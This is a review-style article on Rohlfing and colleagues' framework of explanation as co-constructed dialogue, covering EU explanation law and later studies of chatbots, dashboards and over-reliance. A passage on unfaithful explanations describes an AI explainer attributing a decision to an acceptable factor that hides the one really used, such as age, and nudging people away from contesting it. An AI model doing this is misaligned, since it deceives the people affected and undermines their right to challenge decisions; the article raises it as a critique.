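# "Explanation as a Social Practice" (2021): the framework of Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues for explainable AI

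## What the paper objects to in explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it develops methods that explain how a trained model reached an output, using a chart, a ranking of factors or a short text, for example. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that this approach leaves out most of what happens when one person explains something to another. They want designers to treat explaining as an activity that both sides shape together. The paper is conceptual and draws on earlier research in linguistics, psychology and child development. It reports no experiment and presents no working system.

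The twenty authors worked at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany, in fields including computer science, linguistics, psychology, sociology and business administration. They submitted the manuscript in March 2020. It appeared online on 14 December 2020 and then in the September 2021 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*.

Rohlfing and colleagues give two reasons why explainability had become urgent. The first is that neural networks with many nested layers had grown opaque even to experts, while their predictions were starting to affect people's lives in medicine and the courts. The second is that the European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which they read as giving citizens a basic right to transparency in algorithmic decisions.

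The EU's highest court has since explained what the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case, which began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the company behind the check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but the company might meet the standard by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

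The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people significantly affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made it, if the decision was based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment adopted that summer postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, including systems used in employment and education, until 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not postpone Article 86, so it is unclear how far people can use the right before then.

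A well-written letter could satisfy both legal provisions. Rohlfing and colleagues want explanations to involve a conversation, which neither provision requires.

### The job seeker's question

The paper's running example is a person looking for work. A deep-learning system compares this person with similar clients. To optimise the mix of qualifications across the whole group, it recommends a very unusual combination of further training as the best available strategy. The system is the *explainer* and the job seeker is the *explainee*. The *explanandum* is what needs explaining, and the *explanans* is the way the explainer conceives and presents it.

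The explanandum, or what needs to be explained, is harder to identify here than it looks. The job seeker may want a justification to challenge the recommendation, or may accept it and want to know what to do next. After hearing about the new field, such as health services, the same person may have a different question.

A typical XAI tool would explain the output with numbers. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, give each item in the job seeker's record a share of the credit for the output. The method compares the model's output with and without each item, across many combinations of the other items, and averages the differences. The job seeker might see a bar chart with a long bar for eight years in retail and a short one for place of residence. A local surrogate model produces a similar chart. The tool makes many altered copies of the record, runs the model on each, and fits a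 simple weighted sum to the results. This sum approximates the model's behavior on very similar records but gives little information about its behavior on others.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) show in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that such charts can mislead lay readers. A weighted sum cannot express how factors depend on one another, so it could not show the job seeker that a driving licence counts only alongside experience in care work. The numbers also depend on a choice of baseline. Measuring what a salary contributed requires replacing it with another salary, and it is unclear which one to use.

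### Three assumptions under attack

Rohlfing and colleagues object to designers' idea of what an explanation is. They do not dwell on these technical faults, and their objection would apply even if the charts were perfect.

Designers often assume that an accurate and complete description of a system is enough to explain it. Rohlfing and colleagues break this assumption into a chain of beliefs: the explanandum (the thing to be explained) exists independently of any conversation, making information available is sufficient, understanding follows, and understanding enables the person to act. None of these beliefs takes into account who the explainee (the person receiving the explanation) is, so the explainee is treated as passive and interchangeable. They argue that the chain holds only for people who can already judge how a system processes data and what risks follow, and that most people cannot.

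This is partly inaccurate as a description of the tools above, since Shapley values and local surrogates do not describe a system completely. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to scientific models, rough approximations that serve an expert well but that a layperson easily mistakes for the real workings. The objection still holds against the assumption that people will understand a system once information about it is available, and the Court's remark about handing over an algorithm supports that part.

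Personalisation is the usual remedy, but Rohlfing and colleagues think it doesn't go far enough. A personalised system keeps a user model, a profile that may record someone's role, personality, motivation, expertise or available time. The system can fill in this profile before the conversation starts and choose an explanation to match. A job seeker classified as a novice then remains one in the profile, even if the first two sentences of the explanation cleared up most of the confusion. They connect this problem with the field's reliance on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others. They write that developers treat it as reading the user's intentions at one moment, whereas in a real exchange the states of both partners keep changing. They distinguish their approach from work that aims at "just one comprehensive and personalized explanation", which was later labelled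 "one-shot explanation".

The most far-reaching objection is that XAI tools presuppose that someone can say in advance what the explainee does not know. Rohlfing and colleagues trace this assumption to scientific explanation, which starts from a fixed question and aims at an exact and complete answer. In everyday explaining, by contrast, people often discover what they do not understand only once somebody has begun to explain, and closing one gap exposes the next, so what needs explaining is a "moving target". This may also be why a shallow explanation sometimes succeeds when an elaborate one fails.

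Rohlfing and colleagues use the distinction between everyday and scientific explanation differently from its source, Miller's (2018) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller uses "everyday" for explanations of particular facts, such as why a decision came out as it did, as opposed to general relationships. By that definition, a bar chart about one person's recommendation already addresses an everyday question, and Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the field's aims in the same way. Rohlfing and colleagues use "scientific" mainly to mean that an explanation is complete and answers a fixed question, and their claim that XAI has concentrated on scientific explanations depends on this change in meaning. Their point that questions change during an explanation doesn't depend on it, but rests on studies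 of people talking to people, and they say that findings about interaction in general still need to be checked for explanatory dialogue.

### The case for fixed explanations

Some people know their question in advance. An auditor may want to find out whether the training recommender steers women away from technical courses. She needs to ask the same question about ten thousand records and compare the answers, which she couldn't do reliably if the explanations changed with the listener. A developer looking for a fault has much the same need. Although critical, Mittelstadt and colleagues call local approximations extremely useful to experts who know where they fail. Within the range where such a model is reliable, an expert can use it both to explain a single decision and to ask what would happen if the data were different.

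A fixed output can serve laypeople too. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have had to be different for the result to change. In the version they describe, a program searches for an alternative record c by minimising

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where x is the person's real record, f is the model, T is the output the person would have preferred, and d measures how far apart two records are. Raising the weight λ forces the model's output towards T, while the distance term keeps the alternative close to the real record. The job seeker would learn which small change in the record would have led to a more ordinary recommendation. This is close to what the Court suggested in the credit case, and it avoids most of the guesswork in fitting an approximate model. Its weakness is relevance. The nearest alternative may be one that the person has no interest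 in, and a program that never asks cannot find out.

A harder problem for Rohlfing and colleagues is that an explanation can satisfy its listener and still be false. Suppose a chatbot tells the job seeker that care work is growing in the region. The job seeker asks two follow-up questions, is satisfied with the answers, and enrols. If the model actually relied on the job seeker's age, the explanation was false, even though everything visible in the conversation suggests it succeeded. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can attribute a decision to an acceptable factor, such as a postcode or "leadership", that stands in for a legally protected one, and can nudge people away from contesting the result. An explainer that monitors its listener's reactions can presumably do this more effectively than a bar chart can.

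Rohlfing and colleagues have a partial answer in the word "understanding", since nobody understands a model by believing something false about it. They also want explanations to enable people to act in an informed way. But in their framework, the explainer compares what the explainee seems to understand with what the explainer wants them to understand, and nobody checks the explainer's account against the model.

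Fixed outputs can mislead too. Whoever deploys a system can pick a flattering chart as easily as a flattering sentence, and the reader cannot question a chart. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves conclude that people need more dialogue, including the chance to argue about whether a decision was justified. It is probably best to keep both fixed outputs and conversation, and to base every claim made about the model in conversation on a computation that an outsider can repeat. Rohlfing and colleagues neither ask for this nor rule it out.

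### How new the criticism was

Rohlfing and colleagues wrote that hardly any framework treated explaining as something both partners actively shape. That was a fair description of most working XAI tools, but it overstated how new their approach was in the literature.

Alison Cawsey wrote a book on computer-generated explanatory dialogue, *Explanation and Interaction*, in 1992. Rohlfing and colleagues credit her with recognising that a system should choose its strategy, and which prerequisites to include, based on what the user seems to know. They add that the factors she lists can be determined before the conversation begins, and they regard the resulting user profile as only a first guess that the conversation has to correct.

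By 2019 the complaint was common. *Explaining Explanations in AI* called for interactive methods and described human explanation as iterative, sometimes taking several rounds to clear up confusion. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) said existing systems lacked a general interaction model that takes account of the end user, and proposed a dialogue protocol to fill the gap. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues called explanation a "co-adaptive dialog process". They traced the idea that explanation in intelligent systems is cooperative problem solving back to work from 1990 and 1994. They also cited rules for machines that work in human teams, under which a machine should interpret its teammates' signals, adapt when one of them struggles, and be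 able to negotiate goals. These rules cover much of what Rohlfing and colleagues ask of an explainer.

The paper draws most on Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications and faulted XAI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, that they expect one or two selected causes instead of all of them, and that they explain in conversation, guided by beliefs about what the other person believes. He imagines a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, and the program points to the eight legs. The user then asks how it counted them, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why the animal could not be an octopus. Each question arises from the previous answer, so the explanandum, the thing to be explained,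 already changes during the example. But the program only answers questions and never asks what the user wants to know or whether an answer has helped.

Rohlfing and colleagues adopt Miller's emphasis on everyday explanation and conversation but disagree with him on two points. Miller defines the social side of explaining as "transferring knowledge" from explainer to explainee. They accept that this transfer happens but treat it as one step in a longer sequence, in which the partners first have to establish that a topic matters and what about it needs explaining. They also find Miller vague about the "social expectations" people bring to an explanation. In their view, these expectations arise because explaining is an established practice, with roles and routines that exist before any particular conversation.

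## How the framework describes an explanation

The central term in Rohlfing and colleagues' framework is *co-construction*, the process in which explainer and explainee together work out what needs explaining, how to present it and what kind of understanding is enough. They describe this process at two levels. The *microlevel* is the turn-by-turn course of one conversation. The *macrolevel* consists of the roles, routines and settings that frame it, for example those of a job centre where an adviser sees clients by appointment.

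### One turn at a time

The explainer begins with a *partner model*, an estimate of what the explainee knows, wants and understands. The explainer may base it on earlier conversations with the same person or on experience of explaining the same topic. The explainer uses this model to predict how the explainee will respond to the next piece of explanation, then gives that piece and watches for signs of understanding or confusion. This is called *monitoring*, and the signs can be words, gestures or a loss of attention. If the response differs from the prediction, the explainer revises the partner model and changes what comes next.

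Suppose the training recommender tells the job seeker that it compared their record with those of similar clients. It predicts that the job seeker will ask who those clients are, but they ask whether the training is paid. The system should revise its estimate of what the job seeker cares about and discuss money before it returns to the comparison.

*Scaffolding* is help that the explainer adapts to the explainee and withdraws as the explainee's understanding grows. Rohlfing and colleagues cite a study of parents showing their children how to do something. When a child's attention drifted, the parents made larger movements to win it back.

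The explainee also steers the process. Signs of partial understanding or misunderstanding prompt the explainer to adjust, and signs of full understanding prompt the explainer to stop. Rohlfing and colleagues conclude that both partners scaffold each other. The underlying point is that explainers depend on feedback, which explainees can give or withhold. Calling this scaffolding stretches the term, which originally meant temporary help from the more competent partner. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, had already complained that educational researchers used it so broadly that its significance had become unclear.

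People feel some pressure to show an explainer that they have understood. Rohlfing and colleagues suggest that people feel less of this pressure with an artificial system, so they may give it feedback more freely. The researchers cite a finding that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

### Evidence from Lego and wooden blocks

Part of the paper's case for monitoring comes from a Lego experiment, reported in Clark and Krych's *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (2004). The experiment put 76 Stanford students into pairs. One student, the director, had a finished model of six to eight blocks. The other, the builder, had to copy it from loose blocks without seeing it. Each pair built ten models. In 28 pairs, the students sat at the same table and talked as much as they needed. In the other ten, the director recorded instructions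 on tape, and the builder worked from the tape later and could rewind it at will.

Builders who worked from a tape got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for builders who could talk to the director but whose blocks were behind a barrier. Rohlfing and colleagues cite this result when they write that pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors.

However, the tape prevented the builder from asking questions or checking guesses, as well as preventing the director from monitoring, so the eightfold difference measures the loss of all interaction. Another comparison in the same experiment isolates the effect of watching. Half of the 28 pairs had no barrier in front of the blocks, so their directors could see every move. These pairs needed 90 seconds per model instead of 194, but they made almost as many errors (5 in 140 models, against 7 in 140 for the pairs with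 a barrier). Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference. On this task, the builder's replies seem to have brought most of the accuracy, and watching mainly saved time. If the same holds for explanations of AI, a text chat could provide much of the benefit without a camera.

The directors seem to have caused much of the trouble with the tapes. The first builder to use the worst recording got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave it to a second builder, he got nine wrong. The director had given poor instructions and had no way of finding out. Clark and Krych point out that professional writers are understood without immediate feedback, apparently because they have learned to write and revise to prevent misunderstanding. A well-tested written explanation might therefore do much better than an improvised recording.

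Lego also makes understanding easy to check. Builders often held a block just above the place where they thought it belonged and waited for a yes or no. A job seeker who has misunderstood a recommendation has no similar physical way to show what they think it means.

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in 1976, in a study of an adult tutor who helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let the children do as much as they could by themselves, gave verbal help first, and intervened more directly only when that failed. In *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 keynote lecture, Wood lists what such a tutor does, including choosing a manageable task, pointing out features the learner has overlooked, and reducing the number of choices the learner faces at once.

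Wood also describes a later study, in which a six-year-old boy counted a ten-pence coin as one. The girl working with him picked up the coin, said it was ten, and slowly counted on from there through the pennies. Then she left him to count for himself, and the next day he could do it alone. Other children in the study knew how to count on but could not help their partners, because they did not adapt their help to what the partner was doing. This supports the claim that an explainer needs more than an accurate grasp of the subject.

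It is less clear whether adjusting help to the learner works better than other kinds of teaching. The 1976 study described only one tutor and could not settle the question. In 1978 Wood and two other colleagues ran an experiment with 32 children. Those whose tutor gave more help after a failure and less after a success did far better than children taught in three other ways. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found no such advantage when the children later worked alone. Their tutors followed the instructions 68.9% of the time, close to the original tutors' 70%. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit cautions that the result does not mean scaffolding never works, and that much depends on the timing and amount of help.

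Rohlfing and colleagues draw on the 1976 study, which the replication did not test. The failed replication still matters to their proposal, because the most obvious way to act on an estimate of someone's understanding is to help more when they struggle and less when they succeed, and the best-known experiment supporting that rule failed to replicate. Three-year-olds doing a puzzle are also very different from adults with a question about a recommendation, and nobody in the Lego or tutoring studies was explaining an AI system. Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that findings are lacking on which kinds of scaffolding occur in explanatory dialogue and what governs them.

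### The notation and a worked example

Rohlfing and colleagues also put the microlevel into symbols, in which EE stands for the explainee, ER for the explainer and t for a moment in the conversation:

- C_EE[t] is the explainee's understanding of the explanandum at that moment.
- C_ER is the explainer's own understanding of it.
- M_ER(C_EE[t]) is the explainer's estimate of the explainee's understanding, which forms part of the partner model.
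- G_ER[t] is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand.
- Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t])) is the gap between that goal and the estimate.

The explainer cannot observe C_EE[t] and has to infer it from signals. At each moment, the explainer estimates Δ and chooses help that should reduce it. The paper leaves it to future research to determine how to measure and respond to Δ, how to read the signals and how to revise the goal, so the notation is not a complete algorithm.

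An invented version of the job-seeker case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose understanding consists of separate points that a system can count. The system has four points to explain: that it compared the job seeker with similar clients, that it optimised the mix of qualifications across the whole group, which entries in the record mattered most, and what the recommended courses cover. The job seeker says, "So it looked at people like me." The system counts the first point as understood, which leaves a gap of three points.

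The job seeker then asks how to refuse the advice. The system's new goal is for the job seeker to understand three points: that the advice rests on a comparison with similar clients, whom to tell about a refusal, and how to ask for a different course. The job seeker already understands the first, so the gap is 2. The system explains whom to tell, and the job seeker doesn't understand but politely replies "okay". The system counts the second point as understood and records a gap of 1, although it is still 2.

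| Moment | Points in the goal | Points estimated as understood | Recorded gap (Δ) | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first remark | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After the question about refusing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After the polite "okay" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The gap shrinks between the first two rows only because the goal has changed. The job seeker has learned nothing new, so a falling Δ does not necessarily mean progress. The last row shows a more worrying problem. Δ compares the goal with an estimate, so an explainer who mistakes politeness for understanding will see the gap close and move on. The system could have caught the error by asking the job seeker whom they would now contact, which is the nearest equivalent to a builder holding a block in place. Counting points is also crude because a false belief counts the same as a missing one.

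The notation captures co-construction only partly. It includes the explainer's goal and estimate of the partner but not the explainee's, although Rohlfing and colleagues say that both partners negotiate the purpose and monitor each other. In the example, the goal changed because the system accepted the job seeker's question. The same symbols would also describe a system that ignored the question and kept trying to persuade the job seeker to accept the original advice. Adding a goal for the explainee would at least show that disagreement.

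The notation also has no symbol for the AI model, so Δ can reach zero even when both partners share a false account of the model. Ruling that out would also require comparing C_ER with what the model computed.

### Roles and routines

Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that their notation does not yet cover the macrolevel, which can affect what a polite "okay" means. At a public job centre, a client may say "okay" to advice because they fear losing their benefits if they refuse. Someone who types "okay" into a careers website faces no such risk and may mean something else. A system that tracked only the conversation could not tell the two apart.

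The "social practice" in the paper's title belongs to the macrolevel. A *social practice* is an established but flexible pattern of joint action that gives people roles and expectations. People know roughly how explaining goes: the partner who knows more should adapt, and the other should show whether the explanation is working. These expectations enter the partner model before anyone speaks.

Rohlfing and colleagues take the pattern of an explanation from Morek, whose 2012 book compares how children explain things in families and in classrooms. Morek divides an explanation into five conversational "jobs". The partners first establish that the topic is relevant, as when the job seeker remarks that the recommendation looks odd. They then settle on an explanandum, such as the reasons for the advice or the way to refuse it. The third job is to set out the procedures, concepts or causes involved.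 The partners then close the explanation and move on to other talk, perhaps about booking an appointment. A bar chart of factors does only the third job, and Miller's transfer of knowledge also belongs there. The order is flexible. When the system was already on the third job, the job seeker reopened the second by asking how to refuse.

The wider setting also affects what counts as a good explanation. Rohlfing and colleagues mention time, money, reputation and social status, and they note that explaining can change the balance of power between people. Their account assumes that the explainer knows more than the explainee. A recommender may have data on thousands of other clients, but the job seeker knows more about their own health, family and past attempts at retraining. Any of these could be a decisive reason against the advice, and a system designed to act as the expert may never collect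 this information.

Rohlfing and colleagues also leave unclear how a designer would build the macrolevel into a system. They propose that a system should represent both the expected sequence of jobs and the actual course of the conversation, and that a "metasystem" might emerge to connect them, but they do not describe how the metasystem would work.

### Understanding in order to act

Rohlfing and colleagues apply the framework to transparency, borrowing a distinction between *prospective* transparency, which tells people in advance how a system will process their data, and *retrospective* transparency, which accounts for a decision afterwards. Either kind can give people information they cannot use. In their view, an explanation should produce practical understanding, which lets someone make a decision, learn something or complete a task. More information is therefore not always better,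 and partial knowledge may be enough. The job seeker can refuse the courses without knowing how a neural network works. If transparency is meant to increase people's autonomy, its designers have to start from what those people need, and Rohlfing and colleagues warn against making empowerment another burden on them.

This account of what makes an explanation useful is convincing, but it could also justify telling people too little, because an explainer who decides that partial knowledge is enough also decides what to leave out. The job seeker may know exactly how to refuse and still need to be told that the model gave weight to their age, because without that information they would have no reason to complain. An explanation also cannot create options that the job centre does not offer.

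Rohlfing and colleagues say that people should be able to act on what they understand, but their notation doesn't separate understanding something from being able to act on it. They also acknowledge that little is known about which forms of understanding people can reach with AI systems. Several of the same researchers later took up this problem. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do or decide something. Each can range from shallow to deep. In the worked example, the system's first four points all concerned comprehension, while the question about refusing called mainly for enabledness. A system that counted the two separately could have recognised that the job seeker wanted a different kind of help.

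Comprehension and enabledness do not always occur together. Native English speakers know when to say "I am reading" rather than "I read", but many could not explain the rule. A person may also know a lot about fibres and spinning wheels and still be unable to spin a decent thread. Buschmeier and colleagues think that extreme cases are rare, because deep skill usually requires some comprehension and practice tends to deepen that comprehension. This makes the two hard to measure separately, since comprehension can be observed only through something a person does, such as giving a summary. To test for deeper enabledness, they suggest changing the task. The job seeker, for example, might have to deal with a new recommendation that the system has not explained.

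According to Buschmeier and colleagues, people who have enough of both gain *agency*, the ability to control a situation flexibly in pursuit of their own goals. Their article is conceptual, like the one it builds on. They accept that understanding is "not always factual" and give the example of the earth-centred universe, which people once shared as knowledge.

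## Evidence from studies of people and AI systems explaining

Rohlfing and colleagues claimed that explainers adapt to their listeners, that this adaptation helps listeners understand, and that listeners should help decide what needs explaining. Researchers have since tested parts of these claims with people explaining a board game, with chatbots, and with tools that explain the decisions of a separate AI model.

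### People explaining a board game

Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the dual nature*, tested how far people adapt their explanations. They asked 72 people to explain the board game Quarto! to a partner well enough for the partner to win. Players take turns placing a piece chosen by their opponent, and try to complete a line of four pieces that share a property, such as height or colour. The partners were secretly working with the researchers and pretended not to know the game. Some showed interest in how the game is built, meaning its pieces and rules, and others in what it is for, which includes strategy.

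When partners showed interest in purpose and strategy, the share of the explanation on these subjects rose from 28% to 40%, but pieces and rules still took up the other 60%. Explainers noticed when partners were interested in strategy but seem to have taken an interest in the rules for granted. In *Between Function and Meaning*, a summary by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, lead author Lutz Terfloth says explainers adapted "provided that this was consistent with their own explanatory plan".

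So people monitor and adjust, but less freely than the framework suggests. Their caution may be sensible, since strategy means little to someone who doesn't know the rules. The analysis covered the explainers' beliefs, words and gestures, so it is evidence about whether people adapt, but not about whether adapting helps.

Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, controlled what explainers talked about and measured how well listeners understood. Five trained student assistants, whom the listeners took for ordinary participants, explained Quarto! by focusing on the rules, focusing on strategy, or giving both about equal weight and linking each rule to the strategies it allows. Afterwards, 104 listeners answered factual questions about the game (comprehension) and solved game situations shown in pictures (enabledness).

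The three groups did about equally well on the facts. Listeners who heard the linked version did better on the game situations than the other two groups combined, by almost half a standard deviation (p = .030). This result is fragile. The three groups did not differ significantly when compared separately (p = .087), and the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers put back two inattentive listeners they had excluded (p = .111). The test of game situations had only six items, which did not measure one ability very consistently.

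This experiment does not test co-construction, because listeners in all three groups could ask questions until they had no more, and the explainers kept to their assigned emphasis whatever the listener wanted. If the result holds, it suggests that the job seeker could act better on an explanation that connects how the recommender works with the choices it leaves open, which a well-written leaflet could also provide.

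### Chatbots told to monitor and scaffold

The most direct test of the framework comes from Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. Participants spent up to 15 minutes learning about the board game Quarto!, sleep or black holes from Llama 3.1, a large language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers instructed the model to act as an explainer, and for one of the two groups they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both. They analysed results from 277 people.

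The researchers used software to label each turn in the conversations, for example as testing prior knowledge or signalling confusion. The labels come from a corpus of explanatory dialogues that Henning Wachsmuth and Milad Alshomary published in 2022. With the longer instructions, the model asked more checking questions and tested prior knowledge more often. Participants also sent more messages (9.3 on average, against 8.2) and rated the model as more co-constructive (4.1 out of 5, against 3.7).

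They did not learn measurably more. On factual questions, they averaged 74.6%, compared with 75.1% for the group with the basic explainer. On questions that required them to apply what they had learned, the averages were 69.5% and 67.0%, which was not a significant difference.

One possible reason is that the model scaffolded badly. Fichtel and colleagues looked at 14 conversations in which a participant signalled confusion and compared the model's language before and after. On a standard readability index, its explanations of sleep and black holes became about 14% simpler, but its explanations of Quarto! became 38% more complex. Simpler language is only one form of scaffolding, and 14 conversations are few, but the model did not adapt consistently. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of what a better explainer could achieve.

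The basic explainer was also a strong baseline because its users could ask whatever they liked, whereas the builders who worked from taped instructions in Clark and Krych's Lego experiment could ask nothing. Much of the benefit of interaction may come from being able to ask questions, in which case deliberate monitoring would add less.

The group with the longer instructions had more high scores and more low ones, so the instructions may have helped some people and hindered others. Participants who gave more explanations themselves tended to score higher on the facts. Putting an idea into words may have helped them learn it, but people who already understood more may also have been more willing to explain.

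### Explaining a topic and explaining a decision

A chatbot's account of its own decision is much harder to check than its account of black holes, which a teacher can compare with a textbook. When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates more text, and this text is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer. Researchers call an explanation *unfaithful* if it misrepresents how the model reached its output. The chatbot's remark about care work would be unfaithful if the model had actually relied on the job seeker's age.

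The experiments in the rest of this section avoid part of this problem because one model makes the decision and a separate person or system explains it. For example, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used a language model to work out what a user wanted to know. Ordinary software then computed the explanation from the decision model, and the language model put the result into plain words. This makes invented numbers less likely, although the wording can still mislead.

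The computed explanation can also be inaccurate. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, explained neural networks with decision trees, branching sets of if-then rules. The trees gave the same output as the networks in about 97% of cases, but a tree can reach the same output for different reasons.

### Conversation compared with fixed explanations

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues found that people understood a model better when they could choose their questions. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group chose from a list of questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would change the prediction, and read the answers in a chat window. The other group received all the answers at once in a report. Everyone then predicted, without help, the model's output for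 people they had seen before the explanations began. The group that chose questions did significantly better (p = 0.004), although the two groups had done about equally well before the explanations.

This difference can't be due to extra information, because the report contained all the answers. Participants may have benefited from reading less at a time, or from having to think about what to ask. Those who improved most asked more questions and typically began with the most important attributes before exploring individual ones. This supports the claim that explainees should help decide what needs explaining, but not the claims about monitoring, because the system gave its prepared answers however the user reacted.

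The groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the model. A system that monitored its users by asking whether they understood would therefore have missed the improvement.

One weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a made-up attribute that had no effect on the prediction. These people had already read the explanations, so excluding them could have hidden a failure of either format.

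*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) describes a test of whether free conversation helps people understand explanations of AI models. Participants had to choose which of three neural networks would be most accurate on new data. All three made the same predictions on the examples shown but for different reasons, so only someone who understood the explanations could choose well. Human experts, playing the part of an automated system, answered participants' questions. These conversations significantly improved participants' comprehension, acceptance and trust, and their ability to use the explanations. The experiment shows what skilled people can add to a fixed explanation, but the experts could also supply facts that the explanation lacked.

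The largest comparison of a dashboard with automated chat, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), had less encouraging results. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications with advice from an AI model. One group received only the advice. The other four could also consult the same five types of explanation, through a dashboard, a chat with buttons, a similar chat that steered them towards the factors they had given as reasons for their own judgements, or a free-form chat with a system built on GPT-4.

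The abstract reports that chat improved understanding, but the paper's statistical tests do not support this. Neither button-chat group rated its understanding significantly higher than the dashboard group did. The only objective measure compared the factors people gave for their own decisions with the factors that mattered most to the model. The free-chat group did significantly worse on it than the other groups that received explanations. The test is indirect, because someone may know that the model relies on credit history and still prefer to judge by income.

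### Over-reliance

The same experiment shows how explanations affected people's willingness to follow wrong advice. Participants first judged each application alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time. He and colleagues measured how often people kept a correct decision when the AI disagreed, and how often they replaced a wrong decision with the AI's correct one.

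| What people received | Average time (minutes) | Kept a correct decision against wrong advice | Changed a wrong decision after correct advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Button chat | 52 | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Steered button chat | 45 | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Free chat | 62 | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every group with explanations gave up correct decisions significantly more often than the group with advice alone. The free-chat group also did so significantly more often than the dashboard group, but the button-chat groups did not. People with explanations accepted more of the AI's good advice and more of its bad advice, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

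He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", where people think they understand something better than they do. The free-chat group spent almost three times as long on the study as the group with advice alone, and the extra time may have made its members more confident without improving their judgment. However, the researchers did not measure the illusion directly. Each participant saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

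A system that measures its success by the explainee's responses would miss this problem, because someone who drops a correct objection looks just like someone who has understood.

### Correcting a misreading and changing the rules

Conversation might reduce such errors if the explainer looked for misunderstandings instead of agreement. Xuan and colleagues first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, who read explanations of a decision on a credit card limit. When a chart showed that a factor had lowered the applicant's score, some concluded that raising its value would improve the score, which the chart could not show. Participants then asked a chatbot questions, and it answered with a more suitable chart. They often kept their misreading, however, because the chatbot never told them what was wrong with it.

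The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks whether the current chart can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the chatbot explains why and provides a chart that can. They tested it with 316 people. One group saw only a chart with a short note, another used a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but offered no further charts, and the third used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without the chatbot's help. The chart did not contain the answers to six of these questions, so the correct response to those six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

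Among people who saw charts of each factor's importance, those without a chatbot recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions. Those who learned only about the chart's limits recognised 49.7%, and those who used the full system recognised 65.7%. For charts that showed how the score would change as one factor varied, the figures were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%.

Some of this may be habit, because more than three-quarters of the questions that people asked the chatbots went beyond the chart. People often read that the chart could not answer their question, and may have learned to choose "cannot tell". But users of the full system also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, which suggests that they had learned to read it. This is the best evidence here for a form of monitoring in which the explainer treats a question as a sign of what the explainee has misunderstood. However,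 the evidence concerns people's understanding of a chart, and the researchers did not test whether better understanding made people less likely to follow bad advice.

Chen and colleagues gave users much more control. They showed 43 students the rules of AI models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. Some students could only read the rules, some could edit them and so change the model itself, and some could do this with suggestions from the system. With the rules in view, students who could edit them predicted 88–94% of the AI's decisions correctly, depending on the task and the type of editing. Those who could only read them predicted 62–77% correctly.

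The editors had an easier task because they were predicting models they had helped to write. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The researchers had given all the students guideline rules that deliberately differed from what the original AI had learned. Editors could change the AI to match these guidelines, but readers had to predict an AI that conflicted with them. Unaided editing reduced the models' accuracy on the original type of data from 78.9% to 59.8%, but increased it on data that fitted the guidelines.

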